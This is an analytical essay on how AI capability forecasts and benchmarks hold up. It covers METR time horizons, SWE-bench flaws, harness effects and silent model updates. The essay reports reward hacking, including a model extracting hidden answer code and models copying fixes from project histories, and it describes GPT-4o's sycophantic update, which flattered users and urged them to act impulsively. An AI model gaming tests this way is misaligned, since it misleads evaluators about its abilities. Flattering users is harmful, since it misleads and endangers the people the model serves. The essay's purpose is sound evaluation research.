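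Part of the increase comes from reasoning models, which developers train, mostly by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's o1, released in late 2024, was the first prominent one and scored 2.28. GPT-4.5, released in early 2025 without this training, scored 2.09, below even the small o1-mini. But GPT-4.5 was still 0.32 ahead of GPT-4o, so reasoning can account for at most about two-thirds of the 0.88 rise.

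The time-horizon scale may also exaggerate how fast models improved in 2024. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's data without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI the longer they take humans. He found that difficulty was almost flat across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

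METR's figures fit this explanation. The horizon was about 5 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 and 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, so it doubled every 80 days. From there to Claude Opus 4.5, it doubled every 113 days. The second rate is slower, as we would expect once models had passed the easy stretch, but still much faster than the long-run trend. Each rate depends on only two models.

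*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January figures, predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. A developer that devotes 1% of its computing power to reinforcement learning can increase that share 50-fold without buying more computing power. Once the share reaches half, the computing power used for reinforcement learning can't grow much faster than the total. Like Moore in 1975, the commentary used the causes of the trend to predict a structural break, without waiting for one to appear in the data.

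Evidence from Anthropic suggests that growth sped up. From August to October 2026, METR examined the company's internal data, including results from unreleased models. Its main finding, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and attributed most of the speedup to the company's use of AI in its own research.

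Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look more exceptional than it is.

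A single large improvement can also look like faster growth. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's assessment, thezvi concedes that the public models alone could fit a one-off jump with Anthropic's Mythos model, which would raise the level but leave the later growth rate unchanged. The unreleased models make this explanation less plausible because they continue the faster rise.

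### An exponential or an S-curve?

All the forecasts in the table assume exponential growth. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data support a coming plateau equally well. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025:

h(d) = γ/(1 + e^(−r(d − d₀)))

Here d is the release date, γ is the ceiling, r sets the speed of growth and d₀ is the inflection point, after which yearly gains start to shrink. Such a curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, which they put at 6 June 2025. By METR's figures at the time, the leading models released just before and after that date had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes, which implies a ceiling of about 200 minutes.

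*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's regularly updated record of results, explains that METR rejected S-curves because it had seen no slowdown and because a ceiling fitted to the early part of an S-curve can change wildly with small changes in the data. Long before the inflection point d₀, h(d) is almost exactly γe^(r(d − d₀)), where γ is the ceiling and r is the growth rate. Making the ceiling ten times higher and moving the inflection point later by ln(10)/r, or 23 months if the doubling time is seven months, leaves this early part almost unchanged. Data from well before the slowdown therefore can't distinguish a ceiling of 200 minutes from one of 2,000 minutes reached about two years later.

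Ge and colleagues' S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But they measured errors in minutes, while METR had fitted its line to logarithms. A 10% error adds 289 to the sum of squares for a model with a 170-minute horizon and only 0.25 for one with a 5-minute horizon, so fitting in minutes gives nearly all the weight to the last few models. Their curve also has an extra parameter, and they tested it only on the data they had used to fit it. They acknowledge both problems and say the comparison isn't fair.

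A better argument comes from a second model, which multiplies two S-curves, one for a model's basic ability and one for reasoning. When two quantities are multiplied, their percentage growth rates roughly add up, so reasoning can keep the product growing after basic ability has levelled off. In the fit, the inflection point for basic ability came in November 2024 and the one for reasoning was due in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until early July 2026 and then levels off.

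On this view, extending the exponential assumes that another breakthrough as large as reasoning will arrive in time to replace it. Ge and colleagues say that a longer data series can't settle whether one will, and that answering that requires knowledge of the field. But their model has only two components. If progress comes from dozens of smaller improvements, the end of any one would matter much less.

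The simple S-curve failed quickly. METR had already measured a time horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on the old tasks, above the ceiling the curve implied, although the interval reached down to 110 minutes. In February 2026 METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon, as later corrected, was 11 hours and 59 minutes, more than three times that ceiling.

METR's long-run exponential was also too low. Extending Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes to February 2026 at the long-run rate gives only 3.4 hours. Ge and colleagues' second model gives nearly the same forecast for that period, so it would have missed by a similar factor. The trend since 2024 gives 15 hours, which is closer. But METR estimated that trend partly from models released after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so nobody could have made that forecast at the time.

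Later test results haven't shown the slowdown forecast for July 2026. METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes progress as rapid but increasingly hard to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and finds that some abilities are still improving exponentially. The rise in Anthropic's index up to October also counts against a plateau. Progress could still follow an S-curve with a much higher ceiling.

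Growth could also be faster than exponential. In its January note, METR mentions an argument that a fully general AI would have an infinite horizon, so the doubling time must eventually shrink. Suppose the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. Infinitely many doublings would then take a total of 7/0.1 = 70 months. If each takes 5% less time, the total is 140 months. METR notes that changing a similar setting in a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project can move the predicted date of the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data for estimating that setting.

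### What happens to the trend when the tasks change?

The January 2026 revision shows how much the trend depends on which tasks METR includes. METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, removing some flawed ones and adding others from an existing collection. This changed the estimates for the same two models. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6. The horizon's doubling time between these two releases fell from 159 days to 109. METR also replaced its harness, the software that gives a model its tools and runs its attempts, but found that this explained a relatively small share of the differences.

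METR thinks that the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and so measure a slightly different trend. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, tested how the two versions relate for seven models, using the line

log₂(new horizon) = a + b × log₂(old horizon)

If the slope b is 1, changing the tasks multiplies every horizon by the same factor and doesn't change the doubling time. Costa found a slope of 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390, so each doubling on the old scale counts as about 1.2 doublings on the new one. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on the old scale, and dividing it by 1.206 gives 90 days, close to METR's new figure of 89. Nearly all of the change could therefore come from the new tasks, though this isn't independent confirmation, because both calculations use largely the same measurements.

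With just seven models, the slope must differ from 1 by about 25% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 models measured on both versions. The calculation also treats the old horizons as exact, although their intervals are wide.

In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake, a penalty in its software that made the fitted success curves too shallow. If a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks, its odds of success are 4 to 1 and its 50% horizon is 4^(1/β) hours, where β is the steepness of the curve. That is 4 hours if β is 1 and 5.7 hours if β is 0.8. A shallower curve therefore gave a longer horizon for the best models, whose 50% point lay near the end of the available tasks. Removing the penalty shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less.

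Occasional failures on easy tasks have a similar effect. METR recalculated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as if it had completed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This hypothetical model is better than the real one, but its horizon was 9 hours instead of 12, because the fitted curve was steeper without the failures on short tasks. Using other reasonable curves reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%.

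Both problems would matter less with more long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of the original tasks took people between one and four hours, the range in which the best models of 2025 fell. Each task was therefore 7% of the evidence in that range. The January revision raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but people had completed and timed only five of the 31, so the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

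A few tasks can still change the result. When METR left out its public tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from a handful of machine-learning tasks that the model did very well on. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop is noise from the small number of tasks.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged task set as nearly saturated. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The earlier one-year forecasts for Claude Opus 4.5, 19 and 93 hours, were both above that limit, so the existing tasks couldn't have shown which was right.

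### Can errors in human times create the acceleration?

The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. In January METR's best estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 on the old tasks was nearly five hours, but a member of the team wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. An error that doubled all the human times would also double every horizon, leaving the doubling time unchanged.

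ErnestScribbler (2026, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*) tested the trend by allowing for uncertainty in how long humans take on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, because a failed attempt is evidence that a task takes longer than the successful times suggest.

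An error in METR's task-length estimates that grows with task length would change the doubling time. The time horizon rose from 5 minutes for GPT-4o to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which is six doublings in about 560 days, or one every 93 days. If the longest tasks took half as long as METR thought, while the estimates for short tasks were right, there would have been five doublings, one every 112 days. The doubling time would return to the long-run 196 days only if METR had overstated the length of the longest tasks almost ninefold relative to the shortest.

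An error that large seems unlikely. METR estimates that 80% of its task lengths are within a factor of four of the true length, and errors in different tasks partly cancel out, though a shared bias wouldn't. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had assigned more skilled people to the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and the growth look slower.

### Who supplies the record?

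Many AI forecasters would rather predict progress from computing power than from the date, because this would allow conditional forecasts, as Wright's law does for costs. But it requires models whose training compute and performance on a capability measure are both public.

Of the 62 AI systems selected for Costa's audit, which covers evidence up to 12 August 2026, 43 had an estimate of training compute and 26 had a METR horizon, but only seven had both. All 35 open-weight systems, whose parameters anyone can download, had a compute estimate but no horizon. The 26 systems with horizons were all closed, and most developers of closed systems don't publish enough to estimate their compute.

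A line through the seven remaining systems can look smooth without showing what caused the progress, because training methods, data and computing power all changed between releases. The missing models also aren't a random sample, because they include every closed release from 2026 in Costa's selection. The remaining seven therefore provide little evidence about recent progress.

The audit also found that 52 of 71 quantitative results came from METR's time horizon programme. Those results share tasks, human completion times and a statistical method, so they can share errors, as METR's March correction showed. Costa calculates that the 71 results were as concentrated as results from fewer than two equally large sources would be. He doesn't blame METR, whose openness about its methods made the audit possible. He suggests that other organisations run their own long-term measurements, with some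 models in common.

Costa's paper is a single-author preprint. He chose the systems himself, partly because they suited his planned analysis, so his counts may differ from those for all AI models. The counts also cover only public evidence. A developer knows how much compute it used for its own models and can run any benchmark on them, so its private forecasts may have a much better basis.

### How have forecasts of AI progress turned out?

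People who know the measurements well have recently underestimated progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR employee, discusses forecasts for 2026 that the employee made when Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured time horizon, at about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. A month later, the employee already considered the software forecasts much too conservative. By 20 February, METR had added Claude Opus 4.6 to its measurements, and that one model accounted for about half the increase that the trend implied for the whole year.

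The speed-up at Anthropic surprised specialists too. According to thezvi, METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR estimated that it was about 2 times, with a range of 1.3 to 3. That estimate is uncertain and covers only one company.

These cases are weaker evidence than the tests of experts' energy forecasts. They don't come from a systematic sample. People are more likely to write about a forecast that turned out badly, and one unexpected improvement can make forecasts about models released close together all fail.

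Forecasts can also be too high when they concern real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared extrapolations of METR's trend with OpenAI's data on internal research tasks. The length of task that OpenAI's models could complete at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. Five months is a short period, and OpenAI's tasks differ from METR's, so the comparison doesn't refute the trend on METR's tests, but it is a reason not to use that trend to forecast how much research AI will take over.

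METR's November update also tested work that is harder to score. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its own researchers found none of the designs useful. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Nearly all the tasks behind the earlier horizons had answers that a program could check, so those horizons don't measure how quickly models are improving at such work.

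## What do AI test scores predict when developers and users change the conditions?

A company that chooses an AI model by its benchmark score is forecasting how well the model will do the company's own work. The company assumes that whatever raised the score also helps with that work, and that it will use the same model as the testers in much the same way.

According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. Choosing models by their scores is enough to cause this, even if nobody trains them for the test. Suppose a developer makes ten versions of a model, each with a 70% chance of solving any given task, and tests them on 500 tasks. The scores will have a standard deviation of about two points by chance, so the best of the ten will score about 73% on average. If the developer releases that version and publishes its score, it will still solve only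 about 70% of users' similar tasks.

Narrow tuning also exaggerates progress when the tuned tasks are more common in the benchmark than in actual use. Suppose Python repairs make up 90% of a benchmark but only 30% of a company's work. If extra training raises the success rate on these repairs from 60% to 80% and changes nothing else, the benchmark score rises by 18 points and the company's success rate by six points. The improvement is real, but it looks three times as large on the benchmark because Python repairs make up three times as much of the benchmark's operational profile as of the company's.

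A model's training data may also include the answers, because developers collect much of their training text from the same public websites that benchmark creators use.

### What was wrong with SWE-bench?

SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark that OpenAI released in 2024, contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a problem report and the code from before the project's developers fixed the problem. Its fix must then pass hidden tests taken from the developers' fix.

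OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that a correct fix doesn't need, such as a function name that isn't in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.

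These faults make scores too low. They affect about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that solved all the others and none of these would score 83.6%. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which left little room for further progress. The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only problems that models often failed, and faulty tests are one reason models fail.

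Exposure to test problems in training makes scores too high. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact wording from the report for some problems. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these problems, the tests required a parameter that the report didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning named the approximate software release that introduced it.

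Faulty tests therefore increase the advantage a model gets from earlier exposure to the problems. Suppose 16 of 100 problems have such faults, and two models each solve 90% of the other 84. A model with no exposure to the problems scores 76%. One that can reproduce the required details for ten of the faulty problems from earlier exposure scores 86%, though it is no better at programming. OpenAI found evidence that exposed models do better but didn't estimate by how many points, so forecasters can't correct old scores by subtracting a known amount.

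OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder one in which it had found less exposure, but later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human check found 200 broken tasks, and a separate panel of engineers found 249. The audit didn't measure exposure.

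The best models' success rate on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If models failed every broken task, no score could exceed about 70%, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some tasks are broken because they are too easy. For 9.4% of all tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests accepted incomplete repairs. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the whole set, found that 15–24% of tasks were unsolvable. This is compatible with OpenAI's higher figure because OpenAI also counted tasks that were too easy.

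Models can also look up answers during a test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, describes a test by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Claude Opus 4.8 had found the fix in those records or on the web in 63% of its successes. When Cursor restricted access to both, the model's success rate fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

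The figures are second-hand, but they suggest the model didn't need to look up most of the answers. The score fell by only 14 points, although repairs it had found accounted for about 55 points of the original score. The lower score is probably a better forecast for a new fault, since nobody has published its repair yet.

### One model, two harnesses

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, can depend heavily on the harness. The player has to discover the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games, and the score compares how many actions the model takes with how many human players take.

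In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why its GPT-5.6 Sol model had scored poorly on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see past moves and short notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises a long history instead of cutting it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

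OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but later tests by ARC Prize, which owns the benchmark, also showed a large effect. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores for OpenAI's next flagship model, published on the same day in September 2026. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which preserves its hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

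| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Going from low to maximum effort adds 45 points with the Standard harness and less than one point with the Provider Adapter. A forecaster therefore can't assume that the benefit of more computation measured in one harness will be the same in another. Even within one harness, more reasoning doesn't always help, since Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little.

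A harness's effect on one model doesn't directly predict its effect on another either. Retained reasoning and compaction nearly tripled Sol's score. Tripling Astra's 62.7% would give an impossible 188%, while adding Sol's gain of 25 points would give 88%. This comparison is rough because OpenAI tested Sol on the public games, while ARC Prize's headline scores for Astra come from an unpublished set.

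Comparing scores from different harnesses can badly distort the apparent rate of progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, though only Sol's score came from the standard harness. That comparison makes Astra's score almost 13 times as high as Sol's, but it is eight times as high when both use the same harness.

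ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under equal conditions. The Provider Adapter is closer to real use for a customer who will use OpenAI's own settings. Customers can also build their own harness and add tools. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for Claude Opus 5, which officially scored 30.16%. The claim comes from the harness's makers, so it is weaker evidence than ARC Prize's tests.

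Changing the harness can also make new scores harder to compare with past ones. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that Epoch significantly upgraded its harness for that benchmark in February 2026. If scores rose between January and March, the upgrade may have caused part of the rise.

### How should testers count cheating?

The scoring rule affected GPT-5.6 Sol's results in METR's tests even more than the harness had affected Astra's. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

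| How METR counts cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, the usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | – |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a gap of more than four and a half doublings. Even at the fastest rate in METR's January figures, that is about 13 months of progress. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Counting cheating as success would put Sol far ahead of both.

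The results differ so much because they depend on how testers count cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 50% if testers leave those attempts out. The 30% is a good forecast for a user who rejects work done by cheating, provided the model cheats as often in use as in the test. But it may be too low under stricter instructions, because the model might then solve some of the four tasks honestly.

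Leaving out the cheating attempts doesn't solve the problem, since a model may cheat mostly on tasks it can't solve. For Sol, it also left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR thinks prompts and the exact wording of instructions affect how often models cheat, so a user who changes the prompt may change the success rate under all three rules. METR didn't consider any of the three horizons a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models.

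### Updates after release

Developers can also change a model after people have tested it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model became noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened its main training signal, which had limited sycophancy.

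The usual tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test required for release measured sycophancy. This is an example of Goodhart's law. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then used similar ratings to decide whether to release it, so the trial was unlikely to reveal that approval had become a poor measure of quality. OpenAI also expected the change to be subtle and didn't proactively announce it, so outsiders who relied on earlier tests had little warning.

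In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months to find out how often models change. An endpoint is one model as served by one company. Every hour they sent each endpoint the letter "x", requested one token in reply and recorded the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the team flagged only shifts that were large compared with the endpoint's usual variation.

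Monitoring endpoints for a combined 42.8 years revealed 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 a year for each endpoint. If changes came at a constant rate, an average endpoint would have a 65% chance of going six months without one. The rate differed between companies. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no change in a combined 6.9 years. The formula used for failure-free testing then gives, with 95% confidence, a rate below 0.43 detectable changes a year for each endpoint.

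These probabilities can change without affecting a model's usefulness. New hardware can change them, and one of the suspected changes was probably superficial. In laboratory tests on smaller models, the method could detect the removal of about a thousandth of a model's weights. Comparing scores on 100 algebra questions reliably detected the removal only when about a sixteenth of the weights were missing.

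The method could also detect a single step of fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), which may not change a benchmark score. Customers often fine-tune models for their own work, and the probabilities can't show whether a longer course of fine-tuning has made a model better at the customer's task or worse at others. The customer has to test the altered model again to find out.

According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The paper also cites work by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, in which the same version of a model gave a different answer when asked again in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases. The results of two tests therefore have to differ by more than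 this variation to show that the model was updated.

*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that results changed under a model name that should refer to one fixed version of GPT-4o. The experiment measured how much the model, acting as an evaluator, influenced other AI agents. This measure averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper calls an unannounced update the only plausible explanation, but a fault in the experiment's software could also produce identical zeros, and nobody outside OpenAI could inspect the model. Chauvin and colleagues had found no change under the same name between June and December 2025, before either set of runs.

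*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that none of the nine developers it studied published enough information for an outsider to confirm that the model being served was the one that had been safety-tested. Developers deliberately reuse some model names for new versions. DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat", for example, covered ten documented releases in 19 months. Even a fixed version can behave differently with new instructions from the developer or a new filter. Microsoft's Azure service, for instance, adds a content filter by default to models that OpenAI also sells without it.

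One person scored disclosure, and another checked the scores. The findings don't show how often anyone made undisclosed changes, but they do show that the problem has a technical solution for some models. Replicate, a hosting company, identifies each version by a code calculated from its contents, so a tester who records the code can later confirm that the files are identical.

### When users adapt to the system

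A system's measured accuracy can rise even if nobody updates the system. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) asked people to take either both of two boxes or only the second. The first always held $1. The second held $3 if an "AI system" had predicted the person would take only that box, and nothing if it had predicted they would take both. The contents were fixed before people chose, so taking both always paid $1 more than taking only the second.

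In one experiment, 201 people played five rounds and saw the prediction and result after each. The supposed AI followed a script that always predicted "both" for one group and "only the second" for the other. Its overall accuracy still rose from 50.7% to 59.2%.

The rise came from the group for whom the script always predicted "both". By the last round, 30.6% of them took just the second box, so the script was right about the other 69.4%. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. But the second box was always empty for this group, so participants may have learned to take the dollar after getting nothing from the second box alone. No comparison group faced an always-empty box without the AI label, so the experiment can't show how much of the rise came from belief in the AI.

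A single-round experiment provides better evidence of such a belief. In that experiment, 41% of participants gave up the extra dollar when an AI had supposedly made a prediction, compared with 26% when a random wheel decided what was in the box. In the five-round experiment, the group whose second box was always full also kept giving up the dollar about as often as at the start.

Someone who tested the script only in the fifth round would overestimate its accuracy for new users, for whom it would again start at about 51%. Users of real AI systems may cause a similar error if they learn which requests work and stop making the others. The success rate would then rise because the mix of requests had changed.

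### Predicting success task by task

One way to deal with changing conditions is to predict success on each task instead of relying on an average. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems, all with an average performance of 62.5%. One does badly on winding roads and another in fog, while the failures of others follow no simple pattern. The paper proposes training a second model to predict from a task's features whether the system will succeed. The second model can make this prediction before the system runs and without information about how the system works.

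Suppose a car completes 95% of trips on straight roads and 30% on winding ones. If a test has equal numbers of each, the average is 62.5%. The table shows how that average changes when users choose a different mix of trips.

| Share of trips on straight roads | Forecast from the average | Forecast by type of road |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 62.5% | 88.5% |
| 50% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 20% | 62.5% | 43% |

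The car could also refuse winding roads and complete 95% of the trips it accepts. Another car that completes 70% of trips on every road has a better average across all roads, but nobody can find conditions in which it is reliable. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* therefore argues that people choosing a system should weigh predictability against performance. It applies the same idea to language models that clean up data. A team can predict which models will handle each item correctly, use the cheapest of them, and leave items that no model is expected to handle correctly to people.

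METR's time-horizon curve is a simple predictor of this kind that uses only one feature, how long a task takes a human. Fithian found that difficulty hardly changed across tasks taking 2 to 30 minutes, which shows the weakness of relying on one feature. Adding features can help, but it leaves fewer past results for each combination of features.

Testing a predictor on random tasks from the same benchmark is too easy, because many of them may closely resemble the tasks used to build it. A harder test is to build the predictor without one kind of task, then test it on that kind. If a predictor is built only from data on dry roads, its forecasts for winding roads in snow depend on the assumption that bends have the same effect in snow as on dry roads.

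A test on a new model checks whether the old success rates still hold. If an update raises the car's success on winding roads from 30% to 90%, the old predictor will greatly underestimate success on those roads but remain accurate for straight ones. The road categories and the user's mix of trips still apply, so only the success rates need to be measured again. With 100 trips on each kind of road, the standard error of each rate is at most five percentage points. A new harness requires the same check, because changing the harness changed Astra's results as much as a new model might have.

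Using the predictor can also hide evidence that it is out of date. If a company gives a model only the tasks it is predicted to complete, the company will have no results for the others, and an update could make the model good at them without anyone noticing. The company can prevent this by occasionally assigning the model a rejected task when failure would do little harm. Assigning one in 20 of 2,000 rejected tasks would give 100 results, easily enough to detect a rise in the success rate from 30% to 90%.

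## Have forecasts about AI changed how AI is developed?

People who build, fund and regulate AI read forecasts about it and may change their plans in response. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) claim that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent and make regulation seem urgent, which may speed up development. They also claim that pessimistic forecasts may reduce investment or make people complacent, which may slow it down.

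The claims are plausible, but the evidence cited for them is about computer chips, namely Moore's remark about a self-fulfilling prophecy and the 1994 semiconductor roadmap. The passage names no investor, researcher or government that changed course because of an AI forecast. Language models (GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus) did most of the drafting, while human researchers directed, checked and revised the text. The passage is therefore only as strong as its sources and shouldn't be read as testimony from people who saw forecasts change decisions.

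Sarma and colleagues write that decision-makers have historically underused forecasts, partly because a forecast rarely shows how a decision would change the outcome. They also rate investment as a robust sign that the industry expects progress soon. If forecasts attract investment, that sign partly reflects the forecasts themselves. Suppose a well-known forecast says that powerful AI will arrive in 2032, investors believe it and spend more, and a second forecaster takes their spending as evidence for 2032. The two forecasts agree, but the second adds little new evidence. The extra spending may still bring the date forward by paying for more computing power.

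People can respond to the same forecast in opposite ways. An investor may see a forecast of powerful AI by 2032 as an opportunity, while a safety researcher may see it as a reason to slow development. To show that a forecast changed development, we need to know what it predicted, who acted on it and what they would have done without it.

### OpenAI's dated goals

According to The Information, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in autumn 2025 that the company expected to have AI that could do research at the level of an intern by September 2026, and AI capable of more advanced research by March 2028. The Information called this a prediction, while OpenAI later called the intern-level AI a goal. The statement could be both, like the figures in the chip roadmaps, because the company making the prediction also decides what to build.

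Some evidence suggests that OpenAI organised its work around these aims. According to a summary of Heaven's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026), by March the company had made an automated researcher its "North Star" and was combining several lines of research to build it. But The Information notes that AI companies had wanted an automated researcher for quite a while, so OpenAI might have made the same changes without announcing any dates.

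On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as an AI system that people can direct to do clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work in the research organisation. This figure includes time that agents spend on hopeless approaches. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, it measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

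OpenAI's success rates are closer to what the definition requires. OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether agents had completed researchers' tasks, and it excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but a person had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The definition allows for human direction, but it also includes tasks several times as long. OpenAI chose the definition, the tasks and the method of judging success, so its announcement isn't an independent test of whether it met the goal.

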